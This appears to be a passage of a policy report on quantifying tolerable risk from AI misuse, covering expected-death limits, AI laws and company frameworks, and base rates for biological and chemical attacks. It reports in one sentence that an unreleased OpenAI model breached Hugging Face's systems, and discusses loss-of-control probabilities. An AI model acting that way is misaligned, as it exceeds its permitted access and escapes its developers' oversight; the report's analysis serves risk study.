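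Evans and Verlander prefer a rule from statistical decision theory, minimising expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst gives every outcome a harm score, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is expected deaths. If the score rises faster than the death toll, a disaster that kills a million counts for more than a million separate deaths, so a regulator can be averse to large disasters and still rank options consistently. HSE has accepted a version of this idea in its cost-benefit analyses. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million but considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people are strongly averse.

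### Whether a disaster is worse than its death toll

Public reaction is one reason regulators give for limiting large accidents more strictly. The Federal Railroad Administration's survey notes that people consider one crash that kills ten worse than ten crashes that each kill one. HSE takes a similar view in its enforcement. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions on whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

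Regulators who follow public reaction can let more people die. Suppose the same money could prevent either ten expected deaths from scattered attacks or six from a rare catastrophe. A regulator who chose to prevent the catastrophe would allow four more deaths on average. People killed in scattered attacks lose as much as people killed in a catastrophe, and their families are unlikely to grieve less because the deaths got no news coverage.

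A better reason for a steeper limit is that a count of direct victims leaves out much of the damage. An epidemic that kills a million people would also fill hospitals, so patients with other illnesses would die for lack of care. A large attack could start a war or bring down a government. A steeper limit is a crude correction for risk models that leave out these later deaths and losses. If a model already includes them, the steeper limit is unnecessary and would count the same harm twice. The correction seems better justified for epidemics, which can cross borders, than for chemical plant accidents, whose damage mostly stays nearby.

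The Dutch government has taken both views. *How safe is safe enough?* contrasts its limits for industrial hazards, which give extra weight to large death tolls, with its cost-benefit analyses of flood defences, which count every death equally. It argues that demanding uniform societal limits confuses equity with efficiency. An F-N limit can protect a community from a danger that others impose on it, while a cost-benefit analysis shows where money will prevent the most harm. AI misuse raises both concerns, because the victims mostly have no say in a model's release and society has limited money for protection.

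### When the largest events supply most of the expected deaths

Expected deaths are easiest to estimate when most of them come from events common enough that their rate can be measured. The estimate is much less reliable when attack sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but still account for a large share of expected deaths.

Suppose attacks that kill 100 people happen at a rate of 3 in 100 years, and each tenfold larger attack is only three times rarer. The expected deaths per year would be:

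| Deaths per attack | Average time between attacks | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 years | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | 300 years | 33 |
| 100,000 | 900 years | 111 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 370 |

The total is about 530 deaths a year, and the largest attack accounts for 70 percent of it. Adding an attack that kills ten million people once in 8,100 years would raise the total to about 1,760. The result depends mostly on the largest attack the analyst includes, and historical records offer little help. Thirty years of data would probably contain one attack that killed 100 people and nothing larger, which suggests an average of about three deaths a year. The same problem affects the epidemic size estimates from the biological models described later in this report.

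A tail criterion is less sensitive to the worst case. In this example, attacks that kill 1,000 people or more have a combined frequency of 1.48 in 100 years, and adding the attack that kills ten million raises it only to 1.49. An analyst can compare that frequency with a cap without knowing how bad the worst attack could be. However, the criterion ignores severity beyond the stated size. If every attack that now kills 1,000 people killed a million instead, the frequency would stay the same but expected deaths would rise enormously. Adding caps at 10,000 deaths, 100,000 deaths and so on reduces this problem, but each cap requires a separate estimate of how often such attacks would happen, and there may never have been one.

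### When extinction is a possible outcome

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people. Under a limit of 25 expected deaths a year, its yearly probability could be no more than about 3 in a billion, even if the model caused no other deaths. An analyst who put the probability at one in a million would count 8,000 expected deaths a year, 320 times the limit. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the decision on a model would depend on a guess about extinction, however much evidence there was about ordinary misuse.

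Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, which a count of deaths leaves out. Koessler and colleagues include the value of future generations among the hard moral judgments behind any risk threshold. Some people might regard the loss as infinite. In that case, any nonzero chance of extinction makes the expected harm infinite, so a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as just as bad as a one-in-ten chance.

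Extending an F-N line to extinction does not solve the problem. With α = 1, HSE's extended criterion would allow extinction at most once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Hong Kong and Belgium instead reject any accident that could kill more than 1,000 people, which amounts to a permitted frequency of zero. HSE likewise believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk at any likelihood. But according to the Federal Railroad Administration's survey, a frequency of exactly zero may be impossible to prove, and a developer could not show that a general-purpose model has no chance of contributing to such a consequence.

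It is more workable to cap the probability of extinction separately and limit expected deaths from all other outcomes than to set a single limit covering both. Disagreement about the probability of extinction then doesn't determine how much help with ransomware a model may give, although that probability remains just as hard to estimate.

### Which AI capabilities reach the limit first

The form of the limit affects which capabilities a developer must restrict. Consider two hypothetical kinds of misuse. In the first, criminals make 2,000 ransomware attacks on hospitals each year, and each successful attack causes half a death on average. In the second, someone attempts a biological attack once every 200 years, and a successful attack causes an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The table shows how many percentage points a model could add to an attacker's chance of success before reaching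 each limit proposed at the start of this section. The last row repeats the calculation for an epidemic ten times as large.

| Misuse | Limit of 25 extra expected deaths a year | Extra one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against hospitals | 2.5 points | No limit |
| Epidemic that kills 100,000 | 5 points | 0.02 points |
| Epidemic that kills a million | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |

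The expected-deaths limit restricts help with ransomware before help with the smaller epidemic. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the order reverses, even though the capabilities and the attackers are the same. The tail criterion restricts help with the epidemic first in both cases, and its threshold is the same whichever estimate of the death toll is right.

That threshold would be almost impossible to test, because any uplift large enough to detect would far exceed it. In a trial with 100 volunteers using AI, one additional success raises the success rate by one percentage point, which is 50 times the permitted increase. A less strict cap of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow an increase of two percentage points, which a large trial might detect.

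A limit on expected dollar losses would cover ordinary fraud, which a limit on deaths leaves out, as well as attacks on infrastructure. A tail criterion set at hundreds of billions of dollars would apply only to the largest attacks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses a figure of that size, and adding a maximum yearly probability would turn it into a tail criterion.

What a cap covers also depends on how the regulator defines an event. Suppose criminals use an AI system to find one flaw in widely used hospital software, then attack 3,000 hospitals in a week and cause 1,500 deaths. The campaign counts towards a cap on attacks that kill 1,000 or more people if the regulator treats it as one event, but not if the regulator treats each hospital as a separate event.

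## Why companies and governments do not state an acceptable number of deaths

Regulators have set numerical limits on deaths from reactors, chemical plants and rail transport. The main AI laws and company policies in force in late 2026 set no such limits. They specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely such a harm is allowed to be, so none of them gives developers a tolerable level of risk from which to derive a capability threshold.

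### Severity without a probability

California, New York and Illinois have written nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk into law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 that July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

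The European Union relies on a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to spell out what its AI Act requires of developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs the company's internal decisions, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with the California law and the EU Code.

| Document | Harm covered | Likelihood |
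|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | OpenAI estimates it, then makes a "holistic judgment" |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
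| EU Code of Practice | Severe harm in at least four areas, with no figure | Each company estimates it and sets its own risk tiers |

The phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves a wide range of probabilities open. Suppose one model adds a 1 in 5 chance each year of an incident that kills 60 people, and another adds a 1 in 5,000 chance. The first adds 12 expected deaths a year and the second adds 0.012. A court would probably find the first risk material, but it would have no figure to help it decide whether the second is.

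Even a clear finding would not bar the model, because California uses the definition to decide which risks a large developer must write about. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publishes them and must follow its published policy. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an early draft of SB 53 covered incidents that harmed more than 100 people. Legislators later lowered the figure to 50, which widened the set of incidents developers must plan for but did not limit how often one may happen.

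The state definitions also leave out much of the misuse that a tolerable level would have to cover. An incident counts if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, or if the model has escaped its developer's or user's control. If a criminal gang used a model as a skilled assistant and directed every step of a cyberattack on hospitals, the attack would not count, even if it killed more than 50 people.

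The EU Code comes closer to a risk threshold. A company that signs it must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk and explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company decides by dividing each risk into tiers, which must be measurable, be based on model capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company can choose whether to add risk estimates to its tiers, and its estimates may be in words instead of numbers.

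In complying with the Code, OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but little of this reaches the public as figures. Its published tiers describe only what a model can do. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes takes the precaution of treating the model as having crossed it, instead of giving a probability.

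OpenAI began revising its approach in 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the planned changes in terms of monitoring, alignment and security, and does not state a tolerable level of harm. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit on perplexity would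 be another capability threshold, and it has no stated connection to deaths.

### Governments that do publish numbers

Outside AI, governments are generally willing to put numbers on deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it weighs safety rules against their costs.

The British government also publishes probabilities for disasters in its National Risk Register. The register describes a reasonable worst case for each danger and places it in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. A second scale ranks impact, and its top band includes events that kill more than 1,000 people. The 2023 edition puts a pandemic that could kill up to 840,000 people in the 5 to 25 percent band, which works out to between 8,400 and 42,000 expected deaths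 a year.

The register does not indicate whether that is tolerable. It doesn't need to, because it is meant to help hospitals, councils and companies prepare, and the spread of a virus does not depend on an official's approval. A tolerable level becomes necessary when someone can approve or reject the source of the danger, as the NRC can with a reactor. Releasing an AI model is also a decision of that kind.

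### Lawsuits and the price of a life

A company that published an acceptable number of deaths would give its opponents a statement to use against it. If it had declared 20 deaths a year tolerable and an attacker then used its model to kill five people, lawyers for the victims' families could tell a jury that the company had planned for those deaths.

The usual warning is Ford's experience with the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* made public a 1973 memo in which the Ford engineers E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. They estimated that an $11 improvement to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137.5 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles. At $200,000 a death, $67,000 an injury and $700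 a vehicle, the benefit was about $49.5 million.

Ford prepared the memo for the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a standard for fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The figures covered cars and light trucks across the whole industry, not Pintos hit from behind, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's work. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (Schwartz, 1991) explains this, but many people still believe that Ford used the calculation to decide against fixing the Pinto. In 1978 a jury that had heard evidence about cheap improvements Ford had passed over awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a Pinto. The judge cut the damages to $3.5 million.

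An experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi suggests that the lesson applies beyond Ford. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave almost 500 adults eligible for jury service descriptions of lawsuits against companies. Participants tended to punish a company for weighing lives against costs. They set higher damages when the company had placed a higher dollar value on a life, although such a company would have spent more on safety. The cases were hypothetical and participants did not deliberate as a real jury would, but a corporate lawyer who read the results would advise against publishing a number.

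Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for governments' silence, since US law generally shields federal agencies from damages claims over policy choices. They also do not explain why a company would have no number at all. OpenAI already estimates probabilities internally, even though a court could order it to produce them. California's law creates a smaller legal risk because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest estimate that states its uncertainty should be safe from that provision.

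The hostility that Viscusi measured is a reaction to what psychologists call a taboo trade-off, which sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a five-year-old boy with a transplant or spend the $1 million it would cost on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he finally chose the boy. When he had to choose between two sick children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

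A limit on AI misuse should provoke a milder reaction than this scenario, because nobody can identify the future victims and the official sets a ceiling on danger instead of buying a life. Stating the limit as a share of existing risk also helps. The NRC never had to announce an acceptable number of deaths, because it limited the added risk to 0.1 percent of the risks people already faced. A regulator could do the same for AI by comparing misuse with homicide. At 20,000 homicides a year, roughly the recent US figure, 0.1 percent would be 20 deaths. If the regulator compared misuse with all accidental deaths instead, the rate that White reports for 2022 would give about 230. Stating the limit as a percentage makes it easier to defend, but hides the fact that the choice of comparison can change the number of deaths allowed more than tenfold.

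### Who has the right to choose

Altman and Brockman argue that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They do not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view of risk thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them, because the people at risk have no vote in a company. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

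Legislators have so far left the choice to the companies, even though a company can say that society should choose the number. Under the California and New York laws, developers publish their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Doubts about legitimacy are a good argument against letting one company set the limit for everyone, but they do little to justify keeping a company's working figure secret, because officials and voters can't object to a number they haven't seen. According to OECD.AI's account, participants at the AI Action Summit session warned that putting a threshold in numbers can conceal the value judgments behind it, and they wanted governments, developers, civil society and the public to help set thresholds.

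The public can be asked directly, but opinion polls about AI usually ask whether people are worried or want more regulation, and the answers can't be converted into a yearly limit on deaths. A better model is a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, *How Safe Is Safe Enough? A Psychometric Study of Attitudes Towards Technological Risks and Benefits*. They asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including handguns and nuclear power. Participants rated either the risks or the benefits of each, then said whether its current level of risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

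Participants wanted most of the activities to be safer, and tolerated more risk where they saw more benefit. The sample was small and far from representative of the country. The question format is still useful because people can answer without thinking in probabilities. If a survey found that people would accept a 10 percent rise in deaths from cyberattacks, and such attacks already killed 50 people a year, the tolerable level would be five extra deaths a year. An analyst would still need to know the baseline, and people's answers might change once they learned how the technology would benefit them.

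### Competition between developers

If only one company states an acceptable number of deaths, it alone is constrained by that number and attracts headlines about deaths. A rival with more dangerous models could look safer by saying nothing.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to pose a critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if doing so does not increase the overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. One reason a company might not want a fixed tolerable level of risk, measured from a no-AI baseline, is that the level would not change when a competitor released a similar model.

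Altman and Brockman want common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They cite OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which the company says made it lose ground to competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

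Competition better explains why a company would not state an acceptable number of deaths than why a government would not. A regulator could impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so none would be at a disadvantage to the others. It would still have to worry about developers abroad, and OpenAI notes that governments increasingly treat the strongest systems as a matter of national security.

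### Estimates too weak to use

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says its main difficulty is the poor quality of risk estimates. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society, but calls them hard to implement because there is little historical data, AI may fail in unprecedented ways, and nobody can model well how people and institutions will interact with it. The forum also expects hard discussions about values, which it wants to hold with stakeholders inside and outside the industry.

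It therefore describes capability thresholds as a compromise that developers can measure now. It also mentions an approach Meta has adopted, in which a company lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. Like the state laws, this approach sets the severity of the outcome but doesn't state an acceptable probability.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It treats the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as something to aim for.

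Weak estimates are the best reason not to let a limit on deaths decide a release automatically. Companies and governments can still state a limit when estimates are weak, as the NRC's early adoption of its safety goals shows. If a model were estimated to cause between 1 and 1,000 deaths a year, a limit of 25 would not settle whether to release it, but the company would know which uncertainty it had to reduce.

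The more serious problem is that a published limit gives companies a motive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest asking separate specialists about each step of an attack, so that no single person can see how an answer affects the total. But they point out that without a limit fixed in advance, a company that already wants to release a model can decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

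### Numbers that individuals have proposed

Some researchers have named figures, mostly for human extinction and not for misuse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested requiring developers to show that the yearly chance of their systems causing extinction is below about one in 100 million. He bases this figure on a comparison with nuclear power, reasoning that human extinction should be much less likely than a reactor accident. With eight billion people alive, his limit still permits about 80 expected deaths a year.

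*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues, proposes that AI developers calculate the probability of losing control of their systems, but does not set a limit on it. The paper calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who led part of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have meant accepting up to 7,000 expected deaths.

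Neither figure gives a tolerable level for ransomware or a biological attack. Google came closer to a general rule in 2018. It promised that where an application posed a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one.

### Releasing a model accepts some risk anyway

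Companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, and leaving the amount unstated does not reduce it. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a developer might be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with help from its system. If that means one extra chance in 10,000 each year, and the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the developer has accepted 10 expected deaths a year.

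A company that never made the calculation can fairly say that it did not choose 10 deaths, and it may expect its model to prevent more deaths than it causes. But its motives don't show whether the risk was worth taking, and it needs an estimate of the deaths to support a claim that the model saves lives overall.

Some also worry that developers would treat a written limit as an allowance and add risk until they reached it. Britain's duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) guards against this because it still applies below the limit, and an AI regulator could attach the same duty to a tolerable level of risk.

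Stating acceptable numbers of deaths would also expose inconsistencies that are hard to see in capability thresholds. A company's rules on biological help might imply that it tolerates 5 expected deaths a year, while its rules on hacking imply 500. Its managers may have good reasons for the difference, or they may have set the two thresholds in separate meetings with different experts and never noticed it.

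## Estimating how often mass-casualty attacks are attempted

The attempt rate has to be estimated from evidence about people, because capability tests cannot measure it. There are few past mass-casualty attacks to learn from. Analysts usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in past records. When there are too few recorded cases, they use statistics for rare events, rates of other kinds of violence, or expert forecasts. For biological attacks, the resulting estimates can differ by more than a factor of 100.

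### Counting past attacks

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland's START consortium compile from media reports, lists 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. The database holds more than 200,000 events, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* calls bioterrorism "extremely rare" among them.

A list of attacks leaves out people who tried and gave up, and people the police caught first. START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* also includes failed attempts, plots and early-stage "proto-plots" involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) counts 517 events in the database from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents, reports that attackers used a weapon in only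 224 of them. Binder (2025) reports that a successor database lists 593 events up to 2024 and keeps ordinary criminal cases in a separate file.

The base rate depends heavily on which cases an analyst counts. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* found 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. Righetti counted only the people in past cases who would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and arrived at about two in 30 years.

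| What analysts counted | Period | Cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes and threats | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Events of all kinds involving biological agents | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| People who might have chosen an epidemic weapon | about 30 years | about 2 | 0.07 |

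Public counts of attempts also miss plots that are kept secret. US state and local police do not have to report ideologically motivated plots that they stop. For one poison, Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Completed attacks are harder to miss. According to *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims*, the Global Terrorism Database probably undercounts them only modestly, mostly in countries that restrict the press.

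The best-known cases show why so few attempts become mass killings. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to bring on an apocalypse, but its biological weapons failed. It turned to nerve gas and injured about 500 people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 5,500 in Tokyo in 1995, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency preparedness. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon made 751 people ill to sway a local election. Nobody died, but the attack accounts for most of the recorded injuries from biological attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher who died before any trial. According to Righetti, Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine programme.

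Aum wanted mass death but lacked the skill, while Ivins, if the FBI was right, was skilled but had a narrower aim. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) similarly finds that violent non-state groups and individuals generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. A base rate for mass-casualty attempts should therefore exclude most of the people in these databases. Failed plots still matter because they show where attackers got stuck, and so where help from an AI model might make a difference.

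The rate also changes over time. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counted 353 incidents, with a peak of 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year by 2020–2021. The average for the whole period, about seven a year, is less than a quarter of the 2016 count but higher than the counts for 2020–2021.

### What fifty years without an epidemic can show

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. That does not make the rate zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If such attacks happen at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for λ gives the rule of three:

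*upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / n*

For 50 years without an attack, the upper limit is 0.06 attacks a year, or one every 17 years. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be less than 5 percent. The rule gives no lower limit, so the record is also consistent with one attack in a million years. The upper limit depends on how long such an attack is assumed to have been feasible. An analyst who assumes 20 years instead of 50 would get 0.15 a year, or one every seven years.

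Bayesian estimation produces a single best estimate by combining the record with a prior, which states what the analyst believed beforehand. In the simplest version, the analyst writes the prior as if it were earlier data, *a* events in *b* years, and adds the real record to it. After *n* years with no events:

*estimated yearly rate = a / (b + n)*

The table applies this formula to four priors. The first two are standard choices for an analyst who claims to know almost nothing.

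| Prior | *a* events in *b* years | Estimate after 50 quiet years | Estimate after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 in 0 | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 100 years |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 0 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Sceptical | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 years | 1 in 1,100 years |
| Alarmed | 5 in 50 | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 30 years |

After 50 years without an attack, the alarmed prior gives an estimate more than 50 times as high as the sceptical prior does. After another 50 years without one, it would still be 37 times as high. Even the two supposedly neutral priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people, the four estimates would range from 95 to 5,000 expected deaths a year. With no attacks in the data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

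A record without epidemics also puts an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks, but not on the rate of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 20 would start an epidemic. The limit of 0.06 epidemics a year would then allow 1.2 attempts a year, almost all of which would fail and might never come to light. If AI tripled the chance of success, the same number of attempts would cause 0.18 epidemics a year, or about one every five or six years. The lack of past epidemics is therefore weak reassurance about a technology whose main danger is that it would make attempts more likely to succeed.

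### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Large attacks are rare, but small ones are common enough to study, and their sizes may follow a pattern that extends to the large ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this idea in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* to estimate how likely an attack the size of 11 September 2001 had been. They started with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, removed the 2001 attack on New York, and fitted a curve to the attacks that killed ten or more people.

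Their main curve was a power law in which the probability that an attack kills *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −2.4, so attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. The fitted chance that a deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people, the New York toll, was 0.000027. Over 40 years and 13,274 attacks, this gives 0.36 expected attacks of at least that size and about a 30 percent chance of one or more.

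Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with two other curves that fitted the data about as well, and got 19 and 11 percent. When they also estimated from the data where the tail of large attacks begins, the power law gave 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67. They concluded that the 2001 attack was not a statistical fluke, which each of the curves supports. But the estimates differ too much to show whether a limit on the yearly chance of such an attack has been exceeded.

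The steepness of the curve also determines whether small or large attacks cause most of the deaths. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks in each tenfold size range cause about 40 percent as many deaths in total as those in the range below, so smaller attacks account for most deaths. For international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries, the exponent was 1.93, so each larger range causes slightly more deaths than the one below.

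Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the assumed number of deadly attacks. With 2,000 a year, the three curves gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on that scale within the decade. With 400 a year the range was 4 to 12 percent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 percent. The actual number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share of attacks that killed ten or more people stayed near 8 percent.

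The method assumes that the process behind attacks stays roughly the same and that one attack does not affect the next. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned both the independence of attacks and how to model extreme events. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that their figures hold only under past prevention efforts. They also found that chemical and biological attacks tended to be large, but that their rarity at every size outweighed this. Extrapolation therefore gives a reasonable baseline for terrorism as a whole, but it cannot show what happens when a new tool changes who can carry out an attack.

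### Borrowing rates from other kinds of violence

There are almost no cases of epidemic terrorism, so analysts can instead study reference classes, which are similar acts that may be rarer or more common. Righetti counts an attempt only if someone puts in at least a month of serious effort, and compares such attempts with the acts in this table. The rates in the table come from his figures.

| Reference class | Cases | Yearly rate per million people in the group |
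|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots who tried to crash their passengers deliberately | 6, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |
| US mass shootings | 845, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
| US mass shootings in public places | 158, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
| Science and engineering graduates who pursued biological agents | about 6.5, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |

An annual rate of attempts per million capable people is more useful than an annual total because AI may change how many people are capable of an attack. If 20 million people have the relevant training and 0.01 per million try each year, there will be 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years. If AI makes another 20 million people capable, the same rate gives 0.4 attempts a year. This assumes that the newly capable people are as likely to try as those who were already capable.

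None of the comparison cases closely resembles epidemic terrorism. Righetti assumes it is at least ten times rarer than mass murder by suicidal pilots, because a pilot is already at the controls and needs minutes rather than months. Databases of killers leave out people who gave up. In the biological cases, education level is known for only about half of the people, and he assumes that the rest are similar.

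A small error can also change the estimate by more than any of these adjustments. Righetti's main text gives the rate of presidential plots as 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. His appendix gives the correct rate of one per 400 million person-years, based on 32 plots among 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, or about 14 billion person-years. The main text's figure is about 30 times too high, and he uses it as one of several guides to the rates in his model.

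Righetti tried two other approaches. In the first, he estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, then applied the rates at which other extremists turn to violence. That gave about 0.1 attempts a year among all US adults and 0.01 among science graduates, with an uncertainty of more than a hundredfold. The second used a survey in which 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters estimated what share of biologists with laboratory doctorates, and of science graduates, would spend at least a month on such a weapon in 2026. Typical answers were about one in 100,000 for the biologists and one in ten million for the science graduates. With 150,000 such biologists and 20 million science graduates, this comes to 3.5 attempts a year.

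The survey figure is 50 times the rate in the case records. It is probably too high, although many attempts may remain secret. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and two of them estimated a group's share at one in 1,000. People are also bad at telling one in 100,000 from one in ten million when neither corresponds to anything they have seen. The case-based rate is a better starting point, as long as the analyst allows for a true rate several times higher.

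### Whether easier attacks would mean more attempts

Suppose an AI model triples the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Expected harm triples if the number of attempts stays the same, but rises ninefold if attempts increase in proportion to the chance of success. Capability tests cannot show how the number of attempts would change.

The argument for a rise in attempts is that attackers weigh effort against reward. Righetti points out that somebody who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to begin than somebody who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Some terrorists have said they avoided infectious weapons because of the difficulty, and lone attackers usually choose simple plots. Righetti's interviewees said that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber who wanted industrial society to collapse, might have tried such weapons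 if the biology had been easier. Publicity could add to the rise, since mass shootings and suicides may inspire imitators.

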